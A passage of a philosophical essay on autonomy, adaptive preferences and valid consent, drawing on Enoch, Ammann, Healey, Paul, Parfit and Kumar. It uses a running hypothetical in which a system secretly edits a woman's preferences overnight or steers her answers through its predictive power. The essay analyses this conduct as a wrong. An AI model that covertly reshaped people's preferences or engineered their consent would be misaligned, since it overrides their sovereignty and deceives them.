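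A milder case makes the historical view look less obvious. Phil has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons give him the opposite belief overnight. On Saturday he helps to build a house for charity and, for the first time, thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers would deny him that credit. Phil was already kind and often built houses for charity, so the surgeons changed him much less than they changed the woman with a killer's values.

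On John Christman's historical account, whether a preference is autonomous depends on how the person would regard the way she acquired it. In his early version, a preference is autonomous if she would have endorsed its causes had she reflected on them. His later version requires only that such reflection wouldn't leave her alienated from the preference. A doctor who realises that she chose medicine because her mother praised her for it at six might feel uncomfortable but carry on practising. Beth would presumably be horrified to learn about the neuroscientists. Christman can therefore treat the two cases differently without requiring people to have approved of every influence on them.

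Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, gives the hardest counterexample. A woman grows up in a highly conservative society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to do the same, and nothing in her hierarchy of preferences conflicts with this. Frankfurt and Christman have to count her as autonomous once oppression has shaped her preferences deeply enough. Enoch thinks the lack of any inner conflict makes her less autonomous. He considers a reply on Frankfurt's behalf, that she no longer has a self that could object, and says this would mark oppression's complete victory over her.

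### What she wants and who has power over her

Substantive accounts of autonomy limit which preferences or circumstances are compatible with it. On the simplest of these accounts, the woman's preference isn't autonomous because nobody can autonomously prefer to starve herself for the sake of overfed relatives. Enoch agrees that her preference isn't autonomous but thinks this is the wrong reason. Another woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expects wives to do so, and her choice could be entirely her own. The simple account also fails to rule out some preferences that aren't autonomous. If someone brainwashes a bully into kindness, there is nothing wrong with what the bully now wants, but he didn't arrive at it himself.

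Marina Oshana looks at the person's situation instead. On her relational account, a person is autonomous only if other people don't have control over how she lives. A man who willingly becomes a slave and stays glad of it isn't autonomous, because his master decides what he may do. Other relational theorists emphasise self-respect and self-trust. A person needs these to form her own point of view, and the people around her can destroy them.

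Oshana's approach explains what is wrong with domination even when it doesn't affect the victim's preferences. A dissident who spends twenty years in prison and refuses to sign a confession is a harder case for it. His guards control nearly everything he does, yet he seems a model of self-government. Oshana could say that his convictions are his own even though his life isn't. That seems right, but it means that her account applies mainly to whole lives and can't settle whether one particular preference belongs to a person. It does explain, as accounts of single preferences don't, why Ruth would be less autonomous if a system could edit her at any time, even if it never did.

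Critics accuse substantive and relational theorists of paternalism. Telling a contented wife that her preferences aren't autonomous can sound like an insult and a first step towards overruling her. Enoch replies to the charge of insult that the fault is in her circumstances and that nobody has questioned her agency. To answer the worry about overruling her, he distinguishes two values that people call autonomy, nonalienation (living by one's own deep commitments) and sovereignty (having the last word). He discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a Mormon woman in a polygamous marriage, who might say that she doesn't care which values her choice expresses and just wants outsiders to stay out of her marriage. She could be right to insist on this even if her preference lacks autonomy in the sense of nonalienation.

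A system that considered only nonalienation could do a lot of harm. It might conclude that Ruth's fondness for her flat came from years of bad advice, and try to remove it to free her. Sovereignty gives her a reason to refuse, whether or not the system is right about the advice.

### The fox and the grapes

People also change their own preferences to fit their circumstances, without anyone else editing them. In the standard example, from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. In the title chapter, he asks why people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement if the arrangement shaped those wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion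 can hardly justify keeping them from him.

Richard Holton's preface to Elster's book adds that if preferences adapted without limit, satisfying them would give no guidance, because people would be satisfied whatever anyone did. A system that can edit people's preferences is in this position. Elster did approve of "character planning", in which a person who knows her limits deliberately shapes her wants to suit them, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. In the fox's case, a drive changes his preferences without his intending or noticing it.

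Colburn agrees with the contrast but thinks Elster fails to draw it satisfactorily. The problem can't be that a preference forms unconsciously, since hunger does too and eating dinner doesn't threaten autonomy. Nor can the difference be that higher-order preferences guide character planning, because the obedient wife's higher-order preference may itself be sour grapes. Colburn proposes that the problem is covert influence, meaning influence that can explain what a person wants only if it stays hidden from her. If the fox realised that he was disparaging the grapes because he couldn't reach them, he could no longer sincerely explain his indifference by their sourness. By contrast, someone who takes up chess after an injury ends her football career can know exactly why she did so and still love chess.

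Enoch distinguishes forming an adaptive preference from settling for a second choice. In his example, a teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, and least of all a lawyer. She discovers that she isn't good enough at music and takes up philosophy. Her ranking hasn't changed, so her preferences haven't adapted. She has an adaptive preference only if she comes to prefer philosophy even to a career as a great composer, and does so because music is closed to her.

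The same distinction applies to contentment. Enoch cites research, reported by Peter Railton, which found that people with permanent colostomy bags are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than people whose bags are temporary. Those with permanent bags still say they would prefer a life without one. So Ruth could grow happy in her flat and still prefer the village, and a system meant only to spare her misery would not need to change her preference.

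Donald Bruckner, whose definition Enoch takes as a starting point, argues that many adaptive preferences that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He would tell the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. This fits ordinary cases, such as a man who loses a leg and becomes devoted to swimming. He has adapted to his options, and few philosophers would tell him to keep longing to run. But a harsh upbringing, or someone who edits a person's preferences, can also produce a favorable appraisal. Bruckner concedes that reflective endorsement needs more work, since people can endorse irrational things and requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

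Enoch grants that adapting one's preferences is often a very good idea. He still finds something irrational in it, because the reason for the change is the benefit of wanting something rather than any merit in the thing itself. If someone pays you to want a saucer of mud, the money makes it useful to want the mud but doesn't make the mud any nicer. The teenager who persuades herself that philosophy is better than music does something similar to escape disappointment. Enoch doesn't think this makes her preference any less her own.

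### Preferences that injustice has shaped

According to Enoch, a preference lacks autonomy when an injustice to the person has shaped it in the appropriate way. In his version of the fable, the fox was entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop took them away because he needed a story. If the fox then stops wanting grapes, his indifference isn't autonomous. In the original fable, the grapes hang too high and nobody has wronged the fox, so his indifference may be silly but it is his own. Enoch's proposal also explains why the hungry wife's preference isn't autonomous, since it comes from her society's routine violation of her rights. This explanation doesn't assume that nobody could autonomously choose to go hungry.

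A preference can be a person's own even if an injustice helped cause it. If a man spends years locked in a kidnapper's room with little but a piano and comes to love playing it, that love seems to be his own after his release. Enoch says that an injustice makes a preference less autonomous only if it shapes the preference in virtue of being an injustice, and he admits that this condition isn't fully clear. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice is and the larger its part in producing the preference.

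One objection to Enoch's proposal is that, on a demanding theory of justice, hardly anyone's preferences would be fully autonomous. Enoch replies that this may be sad but isn't implausible, and that it is a complaint about politics more than about his theory. The proposal also makes it hard to use autonomy to find out which changes of preference wrong a person, because one has to know about the wrong first. We do know about it in the case of surgery on a sleeping woman, since cutting into someone's brain uninvited plainly violates her rights. But people disagree about whether the system that predicts Ruth's every response and persuades her with true sentences wrongs her, so the proposal can't settle that case.

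### Daniel, Elsa and the love of jazz

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. She uses "legitimacy" to describe how a change came about. She thinks it is confusing to ask whether the change itself was good, because the person's standard of judgement has changed too.

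Daniel finds jazz so dull that he falls asleep at a concert a friend has taken him to. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves jazz as his friend does. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it too. Something went wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's, and people can see this without having an opinion about jazz.

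For Ammann, the key difference between Daniel and Elsa is how far each determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first few meetings freely, but the cult's methods then took away that control. Ammann uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of a "proleptic" reason to explain how Daniel could have a reason to pursue something he didn't yet value. Such a reason rests on a partial and indirect grasp of a value that the person hopes to understand better.

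A third character, Finley, has no particular view of jazz until an algorithm recommends many videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, reads books about jazz and goes to concerts. Nobody drugged or bullied Finley, but Finley didn't set out to explore anything, and the company's financial interests shaped the algorithm. Ammann calls the case ambiguous. She admits that self-determination doesn't cover everything legitimacy requires, and wants to test her account on parenting and education. Those will be hard tests because children can't choose to stop going to school, yet nobody thinks that learning to enjoy reading there is like joining Elsa's cult.

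The ability to stop a process is also worth less if the process removes the wish to stop it. An editor might change Ruth's preferences slightly every night for three months and give her a button that ends the treatment at once. Each morning she is a little fonder of the flat and less inclined to press the button. By June she can still stop the treatment but no longer wants to. Daniel's concerts also made him less likely to give up jazz, but they did so by letting him hear more jazz.

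In the comments on Ammann's essay, a reader proposed that a change could be acceptable even if the person couldn't steer it. Suppose you have to cross a hanging bridge, and stopping halfway would injure you. The reader saw nothing wrong with being unable to stop if you want to cross now and a wiser, better-informed version of you would also approve. Ammann found this appealing, but she doubted that there is a single wiser self to consult, and pointed out that nobody knows what it would accept. She conceded that her criterion forbids some good things, such as pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful, but preferred to keep it because she thought giving it up risked much worse outcomes.

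A reader raised the sharper objection that we don't want to change our most basic values at all. On this view, Ammann is describing a change in how we pursue those values. Daniel would have valued beauty all along and only discovered where to find more of it. The reader admitted that real people don't clearly separate their basic values from the means of pursuing them. This is a large concession, because a system that had to protect Ruth's basic values would first have to work out which of her wishes those were.

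### The wrong of keeping someone as she is

Ammann thinks a system can also wrong people by leaving their preferences exactly as it finds them, even if its designer means this as a precaution. A society that stopped Daniel from going to concerts, in case he came to like them, would take away part of his freedom to shape his own life. She draws on Mill's argument for liberty, which starts from how often people have been mistaken about what is right or worthwhile. Since we are probably mistaken about some of it now, we should live by our best current understanding but protect everyone's ability to change their minds.

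This ability can shrink without anyone forbidding anything. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse". What we value guides what we notice, and an explicit measure narrows our attention further. Once a school records its pupils' progress in grades, teachers and pupils focus on whatever raises them, and curiosity and wisdom get less attention because grades hardly measure them. People would normally correct a poor measure when they noticed what it left out, but the measure itself makes them less likely to notice. Ammann imagines a man, George, asking an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it picks whatever best fits the values he already has, he will enjoy the hobby but may never come across anything that would have changed him.

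Scoring outcomes by the preferences people had at the start would remove a system's incentive to edit those preferences, but it carries this danger. The system would have no reason to tell Daniel about a second concert, since he disliked the first. Rolling Ruth back every spring is a cruder way of holding preferences fixed. She could never outgrow her longing, because each rollback would erase whatever she had begun to learn from it.

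### Ruth made content overnight

One night the system changes Ruth's preferences without asking her. It removes her wish for the village, makes the flat appeal to her, and makes her glad to feel this way. She keeps her memories and her ability to reason, and nobody tells her what happened. The accounts disagree about whether her new contentment is her own.

| Account | Is the contentment hers? | What the answer depends on |
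|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | She has no reservations about it, and it fits with the rest of her |
| Dworkin | No | The edit got round her capacity to reflect |
| Reasons-responsive | Perhaps | Whether she would change her mind if the flat became damp or the rent doubled |
| Christman | Probably not | How she would feel about the contentment if she knew its history |
| Mele | Undecided | Whether the change reversed long-standing values |
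| Content-based | Yes | There is nothing wrong with wanting a decent flat |
| Oshana | No | The system has power over how she lives |
| Colburn | Unclear | Whether the edit could still explain her wish once she knew about it |
| Enoch | No | The edit violated her rights |
| Ammann | No | She couldn't steer or stop the process |

Mele's place in the table is surprising, since people usually cite his cases against overnight editing. But Ruth was happy in her flat until last spring, so her values never ruled out liking it, and she still has most of them. She is closer to Phil than to the woman with a killer's values. Mele's conditions are only meant to be sufficient for a preference not being the person's own, so failing to meet them doesn't show that Ruth's contentment is hers. They would be a much better fit for the man whom a pill turns away from his spouse, friends and work.

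Christman's answer depends on how thorough the system was. It made Ruth glad to like the flat but didn't change her opinion of being edited in her sleep, so she would probably feel alienated if she found out. A second edit could prevent that. Colburn's test has a different problem. Hidden advertising stops explaining what people want once they see through it, but Ruth could learn about the surgery, still love the flat, and correctly say that the surgery is why.

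Suppose a small stroke, rather than a system, had produced the same change. Enoch's objection would no longer apply, because nobody has wronged Ruth, and neither would Oshana's, if nobody has power over her. But Ruth had no more control over the stroke than over what the system did, so by Ammann's criterion the process was just as bad, though it sounds odd to call a stroke illegitimate. The accounts disagree about whether a preference fails to be a person's own because of what somebody did or because the person had no say. The answer affects what a helpful system should do next. If the contentment after the stroke is Ruth's own, the system should not bring the longing back, and if it isn't, she may at least want to know that the system could do so.

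Enoch allows that a preference with a bad history can become a person's own if she later endorses it autonomously. Perhaps she has to understand where it came from when she accepts it, and her motives for accepting it must not have the same defect. Suppose the system tells Ruth in the morning what it did. If it changed only her wishes about where to live, she can be furious, look through the photographs, visit the reservoir with her sister, and decide after a year that she would rather stay in the flat. By then the wish could well be hers. But this system also made her glad of the change, so the edit altered some of the attitudes she would use to judge it. She would have to rely on attitudes it left alone, such as her dislike of anyone tampering with her mind.

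## What makes consent valid, and when it must be given

If the system that changed Ruth's preferences overnight had asked her the evening before, and she had given valid consent, the same operation would not have wronged her. Other people normally have a duty not to touch us, use our property or read our private papers, and Healey describes consent as releasing them from that duty. Enoch borrows examples from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, for whom consent distinguishes a football tackle from a battery and a dinner party from a trespass.

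Consent can release someone only from a duty they have, so the system needs Ruth's permission to operate on her brain but can mention her old neighbours without it. Permission also doesn't oblige anyone to go ahead. A surgeon can still refuse to do an operation they think is a bad idea, even if the patient has agreed to it.

Medical ethics usually sets three conditions for valid consent: the patient must be competent (able to understand and make the decision), have the relevant information, and choose voluntarily, without force or threats. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026), an article about consent in American law, reports general agreement that such factors affect how much moral weight consent carries, although philosophers argue about the details. Ruth's consent would be invalid if she were very drunk, if the form described the operation as a scan, or if her landlord had threatened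 to evict her unless she signed.

### What consent protects

On the usual view, which Healey calls the Gate Opener Model, consent matters because it protects autonomy. A person's rights keep others away from her body and her home, and consent lets her open the gate to people she chooses. If she couldn't consent, she would still have a right against interference, but nobody could give her a haircut or a hug without violating it.

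Healey thinks the model leaves out a shared understanding that each person treats the other's consent as a limit on what they may do. He imagines a woman, Mary, who can put up a barrier around herself by an act of will, so her husband Ted can never have sex with her when she doesn't want to. Ted doesn't believe he needs her consent, but he can't get past the barrier. Mary has complete control over what happens to her and can control whether Ted would be wronging her. Yet something is badly wrong with the marriage because, on Healey's account, they don't share the understanding that Ted treats her consent as a limit.

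Suppose that nobody can edit Ruth's preferences without a password only she knows, and the system tries to guess it every night. It never succeeds, so she has all the control that the Gate Opener Model requires, but few people would want to live with such a system. Healey's explanation may not apply to the system, though, because he traces the value of shared understanding to two people being able to recognise each other as responsive to reasons. He also limits his claim mainly to close relationships, although he thinks a patient cares whether a surgeon she has only just met is guided by her consent. Enoch, who bases consent on autonomy, doesn't answer Healey's arguments but says that much of his own view could hold even if they are right.

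Consent also helps the person who asks for it. Healey discusses Renée Bolinger's example of a world without consent, where a surgeon, Beth, violates Arnold's rights by operating on him unless he stably and autonomously wants the operation. She can't observe his desires directly, and he may stop wanting the operation as soon as she begins, so a careful surgeon would refuse to operate. If his saying yes counts as consent, she can rely on what he said. This is especially useful when the operation would change his preferences. If only his continuing desire mattered, Beth would have a reason to use the operation to make him keep wanting it.

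### Knowing what it is like to want something else

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative. They teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, and they change what she cares about. Becoming a parent is the usual example. In ordinary decisions, we imagine an outcome and judge how much we would like it. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul says we can't do this accurately for a transformative experience, so the decision is missing a value for that experience.

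Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, responds by reformulating decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. His examples are whether to try Vegemite and whether to apply to adopt a child. One way to fill the gap Paul identifies is to treat your future reaction as one more fact you are uncertain about. Suppose that Tom, who has no children, learns that 80% of people like him rate their lives as adoptive parents at 8 out of 10, and the other 20% rate them at 2. He can calculate his expected rating without knowing what being a parent is like: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8.

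But adoption may also change the standard by which Tom judges his life. Suppose he would rate a childless life 6 and family life 3 by his present preferences, but as a parent would rate a childless life 4 and family life, on average, 6.8. If he gives his present preferences a weight of *w* and his later ones a weight of 1 − *w*, adopting scores higher when 3*w* + 6.8(1 − *w*) > 6*w* + 4(1 − *w*), which is when *w* is below about 0.48. He can't learn what *w* should be from a survey of parents. He has to choose between earlier and later desires, the same difficulty that Forrester's desire machine raised.

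A doctor can tell a patient how people usually feel after a change of preferences, but not how much those later feelings should count. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023) argues that the standard principle handles such cases poorly, and notes that patients face them with clinicians who have more power and expertise. *Transformative experiences redefining the challenge of informed consent in modern medicine* says that these experiences can make consent impossible. That seems too strong, since it would mean that many people who agreed to life-changing surgery never really consented. More plausibly, a patient is informed enough if she knows the odds, whether anyone can reverse the change, and that she can't fully imagine the result.

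Ruth is better informed than Tom in one respect. She was content with her flat until last spring, so she remembers not wanting the village. She doesn't know what it would be like to have somebody remove the wish once she had it. A man who had longed for the place since he was six would know even less.

### When the wish counts as a symptom

Suppose Ruth's doctor thinks her longing for a drowned village is a symptom of depression, and she refuses treatment because she wants to keep the longing. If he takes her refusal as further evidence that she is ill, nothing she says can count as a competent refusal, although he would probably have accepted her agreement without much question.

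The usual safeguard against judging a patient's values is to assess how she decides rather than what she decides. Ruth passes this assessment because she knows that the village is under water, can explain what the treatment would do, and can compare life with and without it. The approach works less well for someone with severe anorexia, who may describe the dangers of starvation accurately but give them almost no weight. An assessor could conclude that the illness has damaged her ability to weigh things up, but would then be judging her values.

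Some laws let clinicians override a patient's decision about treatment without finding that the patient lacks mental capacity. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* compares the rules on advance directives in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. People use these directives to record decisions about their future treatment. In all three countries, a refusal of non-psychiatric care is binding even if it may shorten the patient's life. But Swiss clinicians may override a well-considered psychiatric directive if the patient meets the criteria for involuntary commitment, which don't require a lack of mental capacity. Of the three countries, only Germany lets psychiatric patients accept the same risks to themselves as other patients.

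Calling a wish a symptom therefore gives a doctor a good deal of power over it. Whoever makes that judgement should at least not gain from removing the wish, and Ruth should be able to get a second opinion from somebody who doesn't work for the first doctor.

### How much a legal agreement is worth

The more Ruth is misled, frightened or drunk, the less respect her consent deserves. Levinson and Pozen point out, however, that the law mostly treats consent as all or nothing. It has to draw a line somewhere, and it faces pressure to set a low standard for valid consent wherever a system depends on huge numbers of agreements, as online contracts and plea bargaining do.

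They argue that over about fifty years American law has come to rely more on consent while people have lost confidence in it. They attribute this loss of confidence partly to economic inequality, companies that know far more than their customers, and psychological research showing that people often make bad decisions. Some of these doubts are much older. In the early twentieth century, legal scholars such as Robert Hale argued that a worker who needs wages to live doesn't freely accept his employer's terms, and that property law helps put him in that position.

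Levinson and Pozen call the present loss of faith in consent a "crisis of consent". They don't claim that consent is generally worse than it used to be, and they know of no polling that measures this loss of faith. They rely on a long series of complaints from different areas of law, which shows that doubts are widespread among lawyers but is weaker evidence of what everybody else thinks.

They also think stricter consent rules will typically fail to protect vulnerable people if the background conditions stay the same. Imagine that landlords offer a discount to tenants who agree to an edit that makes them like their flats. Nobody has threatened Ruth, one of the tenants, and the form is accurate and easy to read. If she can't afford a flat anywhere without the discount, a longer form won't help her, and it would be better to lower the rent.

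### Agreeing in advance

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement to overrule a person's later wishes in favour of their earlier ones. It is named after Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. In psychiatry, the contract usually takes the form of a self-binding directive. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a qualitative study from Germany, explains that these documents let people agree beforehand to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis. Unlike ordinary psychiatric advance directives, they must be signed by a member of the treatment team, and the patient can't revoke them in the circumstances they were written for.

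The case for self-binding directives is strong when someone has been through the same thing before. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe people who know that mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage, and who would rather have people they trust force treatment on them, however traumatic that is. They have experienced both states, which Tom hasn't. But a directive is most useful early in an episode, when the patient may still be able to decide for herself. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, a study of British service users, identifies this as the main concern about these directives. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that people usually mean such contracts to apply even though the patient will most likely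 be legally competent when she resists.

Prior consent can also cover treatment that the patient won't notice. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* mentions a writer, Singh, who would not hesitate to sign a directive allowing doctors to medicate him secretly if he needed it. Ruth could similarly agree to an edit that happens some time in the next month and ask the system not to tell her when.

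#### Drugs against love

Ulysses had to be tied up because he still wanted to go to the Sirens, and a drug that removed this desire would have made the rope unnecessary. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (Long, 2025) considers a still-hypothetical drug that would dampen someone's love for one particular person. A woman who has decided to leave her partner, and who knows she will be tempted to go back, could take it so that the temptation never develops. By taking it, she would consent in advance to something very like an edit of her preferences.

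Dan Brock called such self-binding a "tyranny of the present", because an autonomous person must be able to revise her plans. Long replies that people who can't stick to their plans aren't autonomous either, and that ordinary choices often close off later options. John Stuart Mill objected that the later person has more experience to judge from. The woman can't know on the day she leaves how much she will miss her partner. Long answers that more information doesn't guarantee a better decision, since recent feelings tend to crowd out older ones.

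That answer works in both directions, as one of Long's examples shows. Brett has a happy relationship with Tiffany until she does something hurtful but forgivable. Still angry, he leaves her and takes the drug. His recent feelings have crowded out the older ones, and the drug makes the mistake permanent. Long therefore wants doctors to control access to the drug, perhaps with a counsellor who asks people whether the change fits their values. He admits that outsiders can rarely tell which of someone's preferences is the considered one.

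The drug also removes a warning that a Ulysses contract leaves in place. A patient who resists treatment she agreed to earlier shows the staff that something may be wrong, and they can check whether the contract fits her situation. Brett has no wish to go back, so he never resists, and nobody has a reason to ask whether he made a mistake.

#### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's best-known case of prior consent, from *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), involves a change of ideals. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says his ideals are essential to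 him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit contrasts the Russian with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's begging because addiction clouds his judgement, and Ulysses' crew can ignore his pleas from the mast for a similar reason. But most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him, and the middle-aged Russian is of sound mind. His wife can think she is still bound by her promise only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made it to.

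Parfit thinks there is such a sense if personal identity consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. These connections hold to different degrees, and when they become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. In that case, nobody can release the wife from her promise, just as nobody could if she had promised a man that she would help his children and he had then died.

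Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can bind only his present self. If the two are the same self, the young man could sign the document, but the older one can release his wife from her promise. The arrangement therefore works only if we treat them as the same self when he signs and as different selves when he asks for the land back. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife as well, so by the same reasoning her promise may have lapsed. The husband also keeps many of his memories and traits, so he may keep part of his right to release her, though it is hard to see how she could revoke part of a document.

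Some courts have reasoned as Parfit does but sided with the later self. Matsumura's *Binding Future Selves* describes cases about agreements between intimates in which judges held that enforcing someone's earlier commitment would constrain her will rather than express it.

Ruth could guard against an edit without any theory of successive selves. She might tell her sister, "If someone changes me and I say I'm happy about it, don't believe me." Her sister would only have to doubt that the new opinion came from Ruth's own judgement, much as the smoker's friend does. If Ruth came to like her flat after a year of thinking about it, her sister should disregard the instruction. Such an instruction works better if it names the cause of a change rather than its content. The Russian couldn't do this because the cause he feared was ordinary ageing.

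#### A person who can no longer change her mind

Some people write directives asking carers to stop giving them food and drink once they have advanced dementia. A patient who wrote one may later reach for a glass of water. *New VSED Advance Directive* (VSED means voluntarily stopping eating and drinking) argues that she hasn't revoked her directive, because she would have to understand what she was revoking. It also argues that she hasn't changed her mind in the normal sense, which would take a new belief about living with advanced dementia or a new attitude to it. Both points seem right, but she is still thirsty, and her wish to drink matters even if it can't cancel her earlier decision. Many carers would give her the water.

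### Keeping the right to stop

Research ethics treats consent as ongoing, so a participant may withdraw at any time without penalty. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, examine what this means for brain implants that let paralysed people control devices with their neural signals. Volunteers in some trials sign a form that says surgeons will remove the implant when the study ends. By then a volunteer may have come to see the device as part of themselves. One user of such technology, Nicole, said that she stopped talking about moving the robotic arm and began to say "I moved my arm". A woman known as Patient R had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. It was removed against her wishes, and she said afterwards that she had lost a part of herself.

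Zhao and Lin accept that the volunteer's consent may have been valid when she signed, but they ask whether it still justifies removing the implant years later, when she knows what living with it is like. They don't think transformative experience is enough to answer this, since illness and childbirth can be transformative too. They give more weight to the fact that the device may have become part of how she acts. Their argument is ethical, and they don't estimate how often people become attached to an implant in this way.

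They argue that nobody should presume the later person is less autonomous than the earlier one just because her preferences have changed, though they don't claim she is more autonomous. If she is competent, what she wants now should ordinarily carry substantial weight. They propose asking for consent again at intervals and treating withdrawal from the study as separate from agreement to surgery, so that a volunteer can leave the research and keep the device. Someone would then have to maintain it, possibly for decades. Hubei Province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant, and Zhao and Lin worry that hospitals will remove implants by default if there is no comparable arrangement for keeping them.

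A gradual edit to Ruth's preferences raises the same problem. If she withdraws halfway through, she may have begun to love the flat but still be homesick. Stopping there leaves her in a state she never asked for, while restoring the old longing would mean editing her mind again. The system should ask her separately about stopping and restoring, and it should have told her at the start which of the two it could do. An edit that takes a second gives her no time to withdraw, so it depends entirely on the consent she gave beforehand.

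### Thanks afterwards

The delirious man whose breathing tube the hospital protected may thank the staff when he recovers. His thanks carry some weight because he wanted to live before he fell ill, and the sedative did not make him grateful. Other patients treated this way complain, so the treatment evidently leaves people able to object.

Ruth's thanks fail the test of the opposite because the edit itself made her glad to have had it. The system could have made her long for the village more than ever and feel glad about that, and she would have thanked it just as warmly. Framing and flattery usually fail this test too.

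Even if her later thanks are reliable, they come too late to count as consent. The system had a duty to leave her brain alone when it acted, and nothing she says afterward changes that. She can forgive it, decline to complain, or choose to keep the result, but forgiving it implies that she thinks it did something wrong. A system that edits her brain expecting her to approve later is acting without her permission.

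Restoring Ruth's old wish for a week, with her memories of the contented period intact, would test her approval more rigorously. If she then asked to have the longing removed again, her request would mean much more, because she would have the longing and know both states. It would also be prior consent to a second edit rather than approval of the first after the fact.

### What she would have agreed to

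Many philosophers deny that hypothetical consent is consent at all. If they are right, the system did not have Ruth's consent unless it asked her, even if she would have agreed once she knew all the facts. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly thought that hypothetical contracts were not contracts at all, not even weak ones. If your neighbour borrows your bicycle without asking, you may be annoyed even if he was right that you would have lent it to him.

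Enoch's distinction between nonalienation and sovereignty helps explain the annoyance. An act can fit a person's deep commitments and still infringe her sovereignty if she didn't actually consent to it. What Ruth would have said is good evidence about whether an edit suits her, but it doesn't give anyone permission to carry it out.

It is also hard to say what Ruth would have agreed to when the change is to her preferences. A fully informed Ruth would presumably know what it is like to have been edited into contentment. If Paul is right, she could know this only by going through it. She would then already have the new preferences, and her approval would count for about as much as the real Ruth's thanks.

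### Acting without asking

If your neighbour took your bicycle to fetch a doctor while you were away, you would probably not mind. Such hypothetical consent matters most when nobody can get actual consent. Doctors treat an unconscious accident victim because he would die while they waited, and because nearly everyone would want them to. But the emergency justifies only treatment that can't wait, so a surgeon who stops the bleeding may not also straighten the patient's nose.

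When there is more time, doctors can do better than guess. *Access to electroconvulsive therapy for people lacking decision making capacity*, a statement by the German psychiatric association, sets out the steps to follow when a patient can't consent to this treatment, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. Doctors should first try to help the patient become able to decide. If that fails, they should look for an advance directive that fits the situation, which binds them whether it accepts or refuses the treatment. Only if there is none may they work out what the patient would most likely have chosen, based on earlier statements and personal values.

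These limits leave little room for editing preferences. If a man is about to jump from a bridge, a passer-by may hold him back and a doctor may perhaps sedate him, but neither needs to permanently change what he wants. The self-modified Idris could also be paused while others looked for something he had agreed to earlier. Psychiatrists sometimes change a patient's wishes by giving him drugs against his will. They can defend this by saying that they are treating an illness, that they can stop the drug, and that the wishes that return are ones he had before. Someone who installs a wish the patient never had can't use that third defence. None of the exceptions applies to Ruth, who is awake and able to answer, so the system has to ask her.

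## Consent given to a highly persuasive system

The system has to decide when to ask Ruth whether it may remove her longing for the village. It could ask on a wet Sunday when she has the photographs out, or on a Thursday after she has had lunch with a friend. If it knows her well enough to predict her answer in each case, then choosing the day unavoidably determines her answer.

Ramana Kumar describes this problem in *Consent across power differentials*, a short post from July 2024. He asks how you can respect the wishes of someone over whom you have a lot of control. You can manipulate any sign you might use to check that you are respecting them, such as what they say they want, and you may do so without meaning to.

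Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different settings, which may differ only in her own manner. Suppose the boy will choose the park if she asks while holding his coat, and a bath if she asks while running the taps. She sincerely wants him to decide, but she has no neutral way to ask. If she tosses a coin to choose how to ask, the coin toss determines his answer. If she tried both ways on different days and he chose the park even with the taps running, she would learn something about him. If his answer always follows her manner, he may have had no preference until she asked. Kumar allows for this possibility and wonders whether wishes are "enough of a real thing" to be what we should respect.

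Kumar lists physical force, support from other people, intelligence, speed, and knowledge as forms of power over someone. Knowledge includes private information that the other side lacks, and he uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to predict and plan in more detail and further ahead. The system can shape Ruth's answer without physical force or support from other people.

Many familiar abuses of power involve a stronger party with an agenda, such as an advertiser or a coloniser who claims to be civilising people. Our intuitions about consent may come mostly from these cases. Kumar sets such cases aside and asks what it would mean to respect someone's autonomy out of genuine love or moral conviction. The babysitter has no agenda, but she knows what the boy will say. Her good intentions make her less likely to exploit that knowledge, but they don't give her another way to find out what he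 wants.

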